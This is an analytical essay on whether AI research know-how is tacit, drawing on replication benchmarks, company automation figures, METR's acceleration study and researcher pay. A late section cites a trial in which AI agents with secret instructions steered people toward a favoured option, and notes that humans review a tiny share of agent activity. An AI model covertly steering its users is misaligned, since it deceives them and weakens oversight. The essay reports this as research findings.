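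Many tests of finished models are public, and companies also keep private ones. Test designers can write down much of what an expert would check, but this takes a lot of expert time. For *PaperBenchX* (2026), a benchmark of 93 tasks in the natural sciences, engineering and robotics, the company UniPat AI had experts list 3,168 criteria. Building and checking the tasks took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, or roughly ten hours per task. A language model can now apply most of those criteria without the experts. But someone still has to judge whether a high score means that the model suits its purpose.

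### Deciding what to try next

Toner and colleagues rank four kinds of AI research work from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of research. They knew of benchmarks for the first two but none for the last two. Researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* also thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas.

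Many tasks on the upper rungs are what Toner and colleagues call "messy". Nobody can specify them exactly, they depend on a lot of context and on other people, and success is hard to measure. These features also make the tasks hard to describe to a human successor. A company can list the experiments it has approved, but a newcomer cannot learn from the list how to choose the next one.

*More Than Can Be Said* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) points out that research often begins with a sense that something is wrong, before anyone has a question. Most research agents start only after a person has put the question into words. Yu and Qiu built a system that questions researchers to turn a vague hunch into a proposal, and judges rated its proposals as more novel than those from a simple prompt. But a language model drafted the hunches they tested and people then refined them, so these hunches may have been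 easier to put into words than a real researcher's.

Lower-level work also requires judgement. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, argues that every stage of social science research has parts that a researcher can delegate to an AI agent and parts that they can't. AI development looks similar, in that somebody can write down a recipe for each stage, but somebody still has to notice when the recipe is wrong.

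### Can an agent work from print alone?

Harry Collins found that nobody could build a TEA laser from written sources alone. Researchers now run a similar test on AI research by having AI agents try to reproduce results from papers. If an agent succeeds, the paper contained enough information for that agent to reproduce the result.

PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without seeing the original code. The papers' authors helped to write the marking schemes. The best agent at the launch earned 21 per cent of the marks. Human specialists earned only 41 per cent on three of the papers after 48 hours.

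Zhao and colleagues turned the speedrun into a series of 19 tasks. Each task gives the agent the program behind one record and asks it to match the next. They measured the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

fraction recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

If the record fell from 300 seconds to 240, an agent that reached 276 recovered 24 of the 60 seconds, or 40 per cent. Some agents got no help, while others got a plain-language description of the improvement, pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-code form), or a short imitation of a scientific paper about the improvement.

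Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference by what the authors had released. For each paper, they chose one central result in advance and set a limit on computing time. In *PaperBenchX*, agents receive a paper, a description of the task and the field's specialised software. A task counts as fully reproduced only if the agent earns more than 90 per cent of the marks.

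| Benchmark | What the agent received | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrunning | Old program, no hints | Under 20% of the speed-up |
| Speedrunning | Old program and pseudocode, with or without other hints | 40–46% of the speed-up |
| RECLAIM | Paper, code, data and trained model | 41% of papers |
| RECLAIM | Paper, code and data | 27% of papers |
| RECLAIM | Paper and data | 15% of papers |
| PaperBenchX | Paper, task description and software | 14% of tasks |

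Some of these failures come from missing detail. Agents did worst on the papers without code, although those papers may also differ in other ways. In the speedrun, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered at least 40 per cent of the speed-up when given only pseudocode, but no more than 25 per cent when given the imitation paper. The record-setters knew the missing details and had written them into their programs. Ordinary papers leave out many such details. Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computation each result required, but could take the figure directly from only 20 of the 100 papers.

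*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) classifies such omissions by how a reader could recover them. Some are in the code of related papers, some are conventions that become clear only from many programs in the same field, and the rest show up when somebody runs the program. The paper calls all of this tacit knowledge, but by its own definition a reader with enough resources can recover every item. Much of it is therefore closer to the missing advice about gloves in the Iranian centrifuge plant than to a skill that nobody can describe.

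Even with the code, data and trained model, the best agent in the RECLAIM study failed on most papers. Failed attempts used only 29 per cent of their computing budget on average. The most common error, in 63 of 400 attempts, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In the speedrun, the manual for a new software tool made two agents slightly worse at using it. A careful graduate student would avoid most of these mistakes, so the failures are weak evidence that the papers' authors have tacit knowledge.

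Agents have also improved. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026. The speedrun results come from models of 2025 or earlier. *Aster*'s developers say that it has since improved on a human record, cutting the time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, and that it was the third AI system to contribute to the record. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their figures probably understate what the strongest agents can do.

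*PaperBenchX* is better evidence for tacit skill. Its tasks include no research on language models, but it tests GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, which earned 59 per cent of the marks on average. A task was included only after an expert had completed it with the same software, so the expert and the agent had similar materials, but the expert also had years of training in the field. Agents often built much of the simulation but failed to show that its results supported the paper's claim. The comparison still favours the expert, who chose the task and decided what would count as success.

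A fairer test would give a competent reader the paper first and then a conversation with its authors. Edward Raff came close to this in a 2019 study cited by Salunkhe and colleagues. He tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code, and succeeded with 162. When he emailed authors with questions, he reproduced most of the papers whose authors replied and very few of those whose authors didn't. But authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and any knowledge they conveyed by email could be put into words, so it was not strictly tacit.

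### The decisions behind 152 papers

Reproducing a result tests whether an agent can carry out other people's decisions. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would make the same decisions itself. They took 152 papers selected for talks at the 2026 ICLR conference, a leading venue for AI research, and made three tasks from each, 456 in all. In the first, the agent received a broad topic and the earlier work that the paper drew on, and had to propose an idea. In the second, it received the paper's idea and had to plan the experiments. In the third, it received the findings and had to write the paper.

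A language model scored each answer against a checklist drawn from the human paper, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. The average score was 0.65 for writing the paper and 0.36 for planning the experiments. It was 0.29 for the idea, even when Si and colleagues counted only the agent's best idea for each paper. These best ideas fully matched 42 per cent of the checklist items about the problem to solve, but only 12 per cent of those about the method.

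The scores measure similarity to the human team's choice, not quality, so they do not show that the missing decisions rest on tacit knowledge. If a problem had five equally good solutions and the human team chose one, a perfect researcher who picked among the five at random would match the team only one time in five. To interpret the 12 per cent, we would need to know how often a second human team, given the same reading, would choose the same method, and the main experiments do not include a second team.

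Some results suggest that the agent often made a different but reasonable choice. Its scores rose when Si and colleagues gave it a narrower topic, which left fewer directions to choose from, though a narrower topic also reveals more of the answer. It scored 0.49 on papers that analysed existing systems and 0.18 on papers that introduced a new benchmark, where researchers have a lot of freedom.

Other details suggest that the agent really did work differently from the human teams. In a sample of 20 cases, 17 of the agent's ideas mainly combined parts of papers it had read, while none of the human ideas did. Its experiments relied on common models and standard measures, where the human teams had often designed something for the specific question. A stronger agent might have done better, but Si and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, because a newer one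 might already have been trained on the papers.

The study is good evidence that published reading alone did not lead this agent to the decisions in leading papers. It cannot show whether the human teams had skill or information that the agent lacked, or simply a different preference. The difference matters to an employer, which can give a successor the missing information in an afternoon and may lose nothing if the successor has a different preference.

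### Whether language models can learn what nobody has written

If research judgement is tacit, whether a model trained on text can acquire it depends partly on the kind of tacit knowledge involved. *The Relic Condition* (2026) summarises three kinds that Collins distinguished in 2010. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have had no reason to. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community's practices, and individuals acquire it by taking part.

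AI researchers need little bodily tacit knowledge, because they work mostly at keyboards. *The Relic Condition* argues that scholars expose much of the relational kind whenever they publish, since someone who reads many of a person's papers can work out how that person reasons. The dispute is therefore mainly about collective tacit knowledge.

Collins and Simon Thorne argue that language models miss this tacit knowledge because they learn from writing, while groups of experts form their judgements largely by talking. Researchers tell one another which published results to ignore and whose measurements to trust, and much of this never reaches print. The laser study supports them, since the people who built working lasers depended on visits and telephone calls. The argument is probably strongest for models trained on public text. AI companies do much of their work in chat messages, shared documents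 and comments on code, so a company could train a model on a good part of its staff's discussions, though the model would still miss conversations that nobody recorded.

On the other side, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that a model can infer what experts respond to from the decisions they make in different circumstances, and describe this in words that help novices, without the experts having to explain themselves. Older methods relied on interviews, so they depended on the experts' ability to describe their own reasoning. But a description that predicts an expert's decisions may not match how the expert reached them, and it may fail in a case unlike any the model has studied.

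Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement cannot be described. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including decisions by software projects to accept code and by ICLR to accept papers. They built three kinds of model to predict these judgements. The first used only properties that a computer program can check, such as whether the code passes its tests. The second added criteria that people can state in words, which a language model applied. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements. If the third predicted better than the second, people shared a preference that no stated criterion had captured.

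Spangher and colleagues found such gaps in every field. Stated criteria accounted for at least 85 per cent of the preference they could measure in software, mathematics, law and journalism, and for 61 to 85 per cent in peer review and creative writing. They also estimated how much the criteria they had missed might have added, so a careless search is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The gap was larger where more people took part in the judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge. Spangher and colleagues claim to have ruled out several other explanations, but not to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge.

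If the gap does consist of tacit knowledge, the result suggests that such knowledge is hard to write down as rules, but it also counts against the view that machines cannot learn it. Spangher and colleagues measured the gap by training a model that learned the preference from examples, much as an apprentice might. The study covers only judgements of finished work, however. A researcher choosing an experiment has to judge something that does not exist yet, and a company has far fewer examples of such choices than there are accepted papers on the internet.

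*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that prove mathematical theorems. A learned model proposes steps, and a separate program checks the finished proof. The program can confirm the proof is correct, but the sense of which steps were worth trying stays in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Automation has moved the tacit part from a person into a machine without making it explicit. Two of the four authors work for a company that sells the memory hardware the paper promotes, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on the hardware.

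A skill stored in a model's weights is neither clearly tacit nor clearly explicit. Nobody can read it, so nobody has put it into words, yet a company can copy it in minutes and keep using it after the experts who supplied the training examples have left. The experts' bargaining power depends more on whether the company can copy the skill than on whether anyone can describe it. Polanyi thought that a state could not direct science because it could never possess scientists' personal knowledge. A company might come to possess some of its researchers' judgement in weights, even if neither the company nor the researchers could describe it.

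## How quickly documents and AI systems capture AI know-how

An AI company can copy a trained model in minutes, but the model first has to acquire the researchers' skill. Know-how also spreads more slowly, between companies through papers, released code and staff who change employers, and within a company through shared code, written instructions and messages. An AI agent may also take over a task that nobody has explained, so the company no longer needs the expert but still has no readable account of the skill.

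### Four months behind the leaders

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares closed AI models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026 its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson put the gap at four months, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This means that roughly four months after a leading company releases a closed model, another developer releases an open one that does about as well on tests.

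A lag in test scores is only an indirect measure of how fast know-how spreads. If it were a perfect measure, the four-month lag could serve as the average wait in the model of unrecorded know-how, where an item waits an average of 1/c years before somebody records it. In that case, c would be 3 a year.

A developer can match a rival's score without learning how the rival did it, by finding its own method, using more computation, or training its model on the rival's answers. The lag can also understate what a developer knows, because it may know exactly what the leader did but lack the chips to repeat it. A single figure also doesn't show how much know-how came from papers and how much from people. The difference matters to employers because they can stop publishing papers more easily than they can stop their engineers from leaving.

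The starting date is uncertain too, because outsiders can only compare models they know about. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by early November 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models, the first of which had finished training in July. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and an open model catches up four months after the release, the open developer is seven months behind rather than four.

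Followers can also be learning faster even when their lag stays the same. The best score on Epoch's index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a four-month lag equals about 5 points. If that pace doubled and the lag stayed at four months, the followers would be about 9 points behind but improving twice as fast as before.

Anthropic's behaviour is further evidence that some of the most valuable know-how could spread in writing. In autumn 2026 it let METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid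 Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster.

If a few redacted pages would help a rival, the know-how in them is secret rather than tacit, and an engineer who knows it could pass it on in an afternoon. McCandlish may have overestimated what a reader could do with those pages, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to be cautious even if the roadmap would have saved a rival only a few weeks.

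### Code, instructions and fewer questions

When a company captures AI know-how, it often does so as a by-product of other work. When an engineer fixes a fault in a training program, the fix stays in the shared code, and the next person benefits without knowing the fault existed. The engineer may never write down the reason for the fix.

AI agents give people a new reason to put their know-how into words. An engineer who asks an agent to watch a training run overnight has to tell it which warning signs matter and when to wake somebody. If the agent restarts a healthy run, the engineer adds a sentence to the instructions. The makers of Fogbank never had a newcomer test their records this way, and an agent can do it many times a day. But the agent may fill gaps in the instructions from its general training, so its success does not prove that they are complete.

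OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some evidence of how AI agents change the way staff learn from one another. Some teams had been holding office hours where researchers could bring experiments that had gone wrong. Several of these teams noticed attendance falling during 2026, and one stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. Its staff thought agents were especially good at troubleshooting the company's own research systems.

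Collins's laser builders had to telephone somebody for this kind of knowledge. It is also close to Sims's transactional knowledge, which is knowing whom to ask and which answers to trust. If a recruit can now get a good answer from an agent, a team that loses an experienced engineer should recover sooner.

OpenAI collected the stories about office hours informally and doesn't say how often the agents' answers were right in those cases. Some of the answers may also have been in the code already, where a patient person could have found them. For those answers, the agents would have made explicit knowledge easier to find, as the Terrier search tool does at Los Alamos, without capturing any tacit knowledge. The distinction may not matter to a manager who wants to know how long it takes to replace an engineer.

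Employees also leave written traces of their work without trying to teach anyone. Anthropic measures the share of its research done by AI partly by examining staff messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Measuring work this way doesn't train a model to do it, but it shows that much of the work leaves a record. Nuclear weapons designers left far fewer written records during the testing years.

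Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI agents produce extensive logs and intermediate results, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. They also warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to notice errors. An agent's log, like Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, may not explain how to tell when to take the same action again.

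Few people read these logs in any case. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how far companies have delegated their research to agents. Its report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), estimates that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agents' activity and leave most of the rest to automated monitors. It also quotes Anthropic's admission that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A company could therefore have a complete record of how its model was developed but no employee who could explain it.

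### What the automation figures count

When biologists bought PCR machines, someone at the manufacturer had understood the procedure well enough to build it into hardware. An AI agent that learned a task from examples may have been built without anyone understanding the task that well. Companies can't measure how much know-how these agents have captured by counting manuals, so they have tried to measure how much work the agents do.

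Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes to track the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. To measure AI's share of research, it uses Epoch AI's scale of six automation levels, from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, "AI collaborates", an agent does large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together. At AL4, "AI leads", an agent does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At AL5, no person takes part. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AL5 system as one that could find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution.

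Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI research and development at the "leads" level in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and no area it measured had reached AL5.

OpenAI publishes different figures. In September it announced that it had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents finish tasks of various lengths without help.

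| Measure | Earlier figure (2026) | Later figure (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of AI research that Claude leads | Under 1%, February | 26%, August |
| Anthropic: merged code that Claude wrote | About 80%, middle of the year | Over 90%, November |
| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday | 3.1, August | 5.7, November report |
| OpenAI: unaided success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23%, March | 46%, October |
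| OpenAI: unaided success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13%, March | 35%, October |

All of these figures come from the companies, and none of them counts people who have become replaceable.

The share of work that Claude leads could rise without any researcher handing over a task. Suppose people do 100 tasks, and agents then take on 35 more that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The agents now lead 35 tasks out of 135, or 26 per cent, but the company needs its researchers as much as before. Anthropic's figure probably reflects both new tasks and tasks that researchers handed over. It also groups important tasks with trivial ones, so the company could depend heavily on the people who lead a small part of the remaining work.

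Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its shared codebase. The percentage measures who wrote the lines, but not who decided what the program should do. It also covers the part of AI research that was easiest to automate. By mid-2026 Claude was writing so much code that human review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A measure that has passed 90 per cent also has little room to rise, so it will show little about what happens next.

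OpenAI defines an agent workday as eight hours of running time. Before June 2026 its agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts for as much as one that succeeds, so the figure of 5.7 does not mean that agents do the work of 5.7 people. If a researcher sets four agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer, all four count. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that by the middle of October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain equipment.

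The success rates are more useful to an employer, who can lose an employee without losing the ability to do tasks that an agent finishes alone. The rates vary widely by task. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 35 per cent of attempts to launch them. They succeeded in 29 per cent of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, and 25 per cent of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models.

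Monitoring a training run takes judgement, and a success rate of 79 per cent suggests that agents have acquired a good part of it. But most checks probably find nothing wrong, so an agent could do well on them and still be of little use in the rare crisis for which a company keeps its best engineer.

OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person. In its September report, it used an AI system to judge whether the agent had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. It also warns that staff may have changed the tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if staff began to delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

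Pistillo and colleagues argue that most current measures record how much agents do, not how well they do it. The companies also have conflicting incentives. A company seeking investors gains by showing that its research is speeding up, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that November. But under Anthropic's safety policy, a finding of dramatic acceleration has consequences, which gives its staff a reason to be slow to reach that finding.

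### How much faster the research goes

METR's study of Anthropic provides a partial outside check. In August 2026, Anthropic's own risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company's published estimates of the speedup then rose from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one model in September to about 1.7 times for a later model, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

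METR worked with Anthropic's data from mid-August to late October. It found that the company's test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's latest partly because it included unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it stressed that this was very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

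METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since announced that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. So the company's summer finding that its pace had not doubled is no longer a good guide to its position. The finding could still be right, though, because METR's wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times, includes values below 2.

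The test scores measure progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, a bias that matters for tacit knowledge. METR acknowledges that this could exaggerate the real improvement. It also thinks progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders cannot settle these questions because they cannot see the redacted evidence.

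Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. It had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and had noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately (METR, 2026).

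Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company as a whole would not work 12 times as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole process speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose agents make half of the work 12 times as fast. Then S is 1 / (0.5 + 0.042), or about 1.85, close to METR's estimate. Even if that half took no time, S would be only 2. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured p, but they show how a large gain for individuals can become a modest one for the company.

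The people who do the other half then matter more, because a month's delay in their work now holds up a process that produces twice as much. Anthropic reports that sessions with Claude spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. In the bargaining formula, the employer loses more value each month without such a person, even if the replacement time stays the same.

### Setting the direction and approving the cost

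METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet on its own make the most important contributions to training a model.

OpenAI similarly reports that its people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That fraction reflects how seldom researchers used agents for planning and doesn't measure how well the agents would have done it.

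In interviews, OpenAI's staff attributed the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people. Researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. Some who worked on the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, had developed solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important suggestions. People may remember their own contributions better than a machine's, but these researchers had also seen the agents' failures firsthand.

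They still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One researcher working on the first stage of training told OpenAI that he or she knew better than AI which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

Agents also need help with work that somebody else has defined. In the six months before September, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. The success rates do not show that agents have the skill to spot such mistakes.

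Judging which of two research ideas is better may be easier to automate than researchers expect. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on standard tests, and sometimes beat human experts. Choosing between existing ideas is simpler than coming up with a new one, but managers spend a lot of time on such choices.

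Approving a decision is different from knowing how to make it. Pistillo and colleagues use "authorization" for the approval of decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive training run or releasing a model. Senior staff, including chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees, still approve these decisions. Their authority comes from the company, which could give it to someone else. An approver is hard to replace only if few others could tell a good proposal from a bad one.

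People can also keep their authority but stop using their own judgement. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, participants worked with AI agents that had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and they chose that option 86 per cent of the time. In a separate Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction. If managers come to approve whatever their agents recommend, a company will find those managers easy to replace, but it may not discover what their judgement was worth until it makes an expensive mistake.

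OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power and 40 per cent of its headcount. But the questions were hypothetical and covered a short period, and a team that had to lose 40 per cent of its members would try to keep the ones whose judgement it relied on. The answers suggest that agents can stand in for many researchers for a while, but provide little evidence about whether they can replace the few who choose what the team works on.

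### When the frontier moves too

In the stock model, the amount of unrecorded know-how settles at g/c, where g is the amount of new know-how each year and c is the rate at which people record it. Agents, shared code and searchable messages raise c. But AI also helps researchers discover things faster, which raises g.

Progress at the frontier has sped up more than once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew about 90 per cent faster than in the two years before. METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled again since October 2025. If new know-how appears in proportion to progress on tests, g at Anthropic has about doubled in a year, and Anthropic would have to double c to keep its stock of unrecorded know-how from growing.

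No company measures c, so it is hard to say whether it has risen that much. In seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled it on tasks twice as long. This suggests that capture of well-defined skills is at least keeping up. But people could already describe these tasks, so the higher success rate may show only that agents follow instructions better.

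An increase in c takes time to have its full effect. If c rises from 0.5 to 2 and g stays at 10, the stock falls from 20 towards 5, but it is still above 10 after six months and about 7 after a year. An employer might therefore remain quite dependent on its researchers for a year after adopting tools that would eventually make many of them replaceable.

The model assumes that people make the discoveries. When an AI agent finds a better setting for a training run, it leaves a log, so the company has a record from the start, though perhaps no one there understands it. Such a discovery gives researchers no knowledge that their employer lacks. If agents came to produce most new ideas, the frontier could move very fast without giving researchers any new know-how. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the important ideas, so a faster frontier probably does add to what researchers know.

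METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in methods, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the study. If progress did slow, the amount of unrecorded know-how would shrink.

### Months for AI, years for the bomb

Know-how about nuclear weapons took years to spread, and the figures for AI are mostly in months.

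| What changed | Time |
|---|---|
| Soldiers at Sandia learned to assemble the bomb without the laboratory's facilities | About 15 months |
| Soviet scientists copied the American bomb from a spy's description | 4 years |
| Factories could build a bomb outside Los Alamos | At least 5 years |
| A physicist became a productive weapons designer | 5 to 10 years |
| Open AI models matched the best closed ones on tests | About 4 months |
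| Claude went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's research to 26% | 6 months |
| OpenAI's agents doubled their success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 7 months |

Much of the difference between weapons and AI comes from how quickly people could act on what they knew and check it. The weapons figures include time spent making plutonium and building factories, whereas an AI company can often try a rival's method on computers it already owns. The bomb-makers also had to wait for scarce, expensive tests to find out whether they were right, while an AI researcher can run a small experiment in a day.

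The timings also end at different points. The Soviet timing ends when a bomb explodes, and Sandia's ends after soldiers had assembled bombs and a bomber had dropped one. Both mark the end of a job, whereas Claude's 26 per cent is a stage in a process that is still going on. That figure doesn't show how long the remaining 74 per cent will take, and companies have presumably automated the easiest work first.

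The five-to-ten-year figure is the time a person takes to acquire judgement. Comparing it with AI would require knowing how long a company takes to restore the work of a research leader who has left, and the companies' measures do not include this. A company can give a new leader every experiment log on the first day, but the newcomer still has to learn which old results to trust, and in a field that moves this fast some of them will be out of date by then.

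The present figures more closely resemble the army's experience at Sandia, where officers divided up bomb assembly and practised each part. OpenAI's agents have made the most progress on work that researchers can divide up and check in a similar way. The soldiers who could assemble a bomb in 1947 still could not design one, and the government needed designers for as long as it wanted new weapons.

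## What AI researchers can still bargain with

AI companies in 2026 still depend on the people who direct their research, although agents do a growing share of the other work. The companies compete for them with very large sums, and the researchers often change employers. High pay is evidence that researchers can bargain over money, but much weaker evidence that they can influence what a company builds or releases.

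### What companies pay

Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. The researcher had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in total, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026). *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, by the Journal's Jin and Rattner, puts the awards at 46 per cent of the company's revenue. Other technology companies averaged about 6 per cent in the year before they went public.

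The OpenAI average covers every employee, including non-researchers, and the shares are worth only what investors will pay for them. Still, some of the pay clearly reflects good outside options. Particle.news's *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee* describes one-time bonuses that OpenAI gave to selected researchers and engineers in August 2025, while Meta was trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

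In a study summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, economists linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. After 2001, the inflation-adjusted pay needed to be in the top 1 per cent rose from about $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The share of the researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent by 2019.

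Researchers who left universities for good earned 63 per cent more than similar people who moved between academic jobs. Their skills presumably changed little when they moved, so most of the extra pay probably came from what those skills were worth to a company. Some of it may have compensated them for giving up academic freedom, since they went on to publish 65 per cent fewer papers a year. The study offers little evidence about the effect of AI agents, which hardly existed during the period it covers.

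Top researchers kept changing employers in 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Google had lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up. Several of the people Meta had recruited at great expense soon left.

Axios reports that some researchers expect their expertise to earn a premium for only a limited time, because AI systems may eventually do more of the work of developing new models. Axios doesn't say how many think so, and they may be wrong, but the belief gives them a reason to ask for money early. A researcher who expects to become replaceable in two years might value a four-year offer at only two years' pay, unless the contract obliges the company to keep paying. Very high pay today is therefore compatible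 with a widespread expectation that researchers' leverage will fall.

### Influence over what a company builds

Researchers also bargain for things other than money. Those who spoke to Axios wanted computing power, freedom to follow their own technical approach, and influence over what their employer builds. Schneier and Sanders cite research in which companies that let scientists publish could hire them for roughly 20 per cent less than companies that did not.

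A company can grant such freedoms to one researcher without giving up much. Giving that researcher a say in whether it releases a model or accepts a military contract may require it to give up far more, and affects everyone else who works there. The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb faced the same difficulty, because they wanted to change government policy, which was a much larger demand than a better job.

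Google's staff won a change in company policy in 2018. In April about 3,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI project for the US Department of Defense. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published a set of principles for its use of AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) counts this among the clearest successes of organised AI workers. Employees at several technology companies also signed letters against work for US immigration agencies, with less obvious results.

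Belfield explained the successes partly by bargaining power. AI companies' products needed constant maintenance, so a dispute soon became expensive. The companies relied on skilled people who were in short supply and hard to replace, and they could not operate with a skeleton crew. However, few AI workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public. Their willingness to act together also mattered. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

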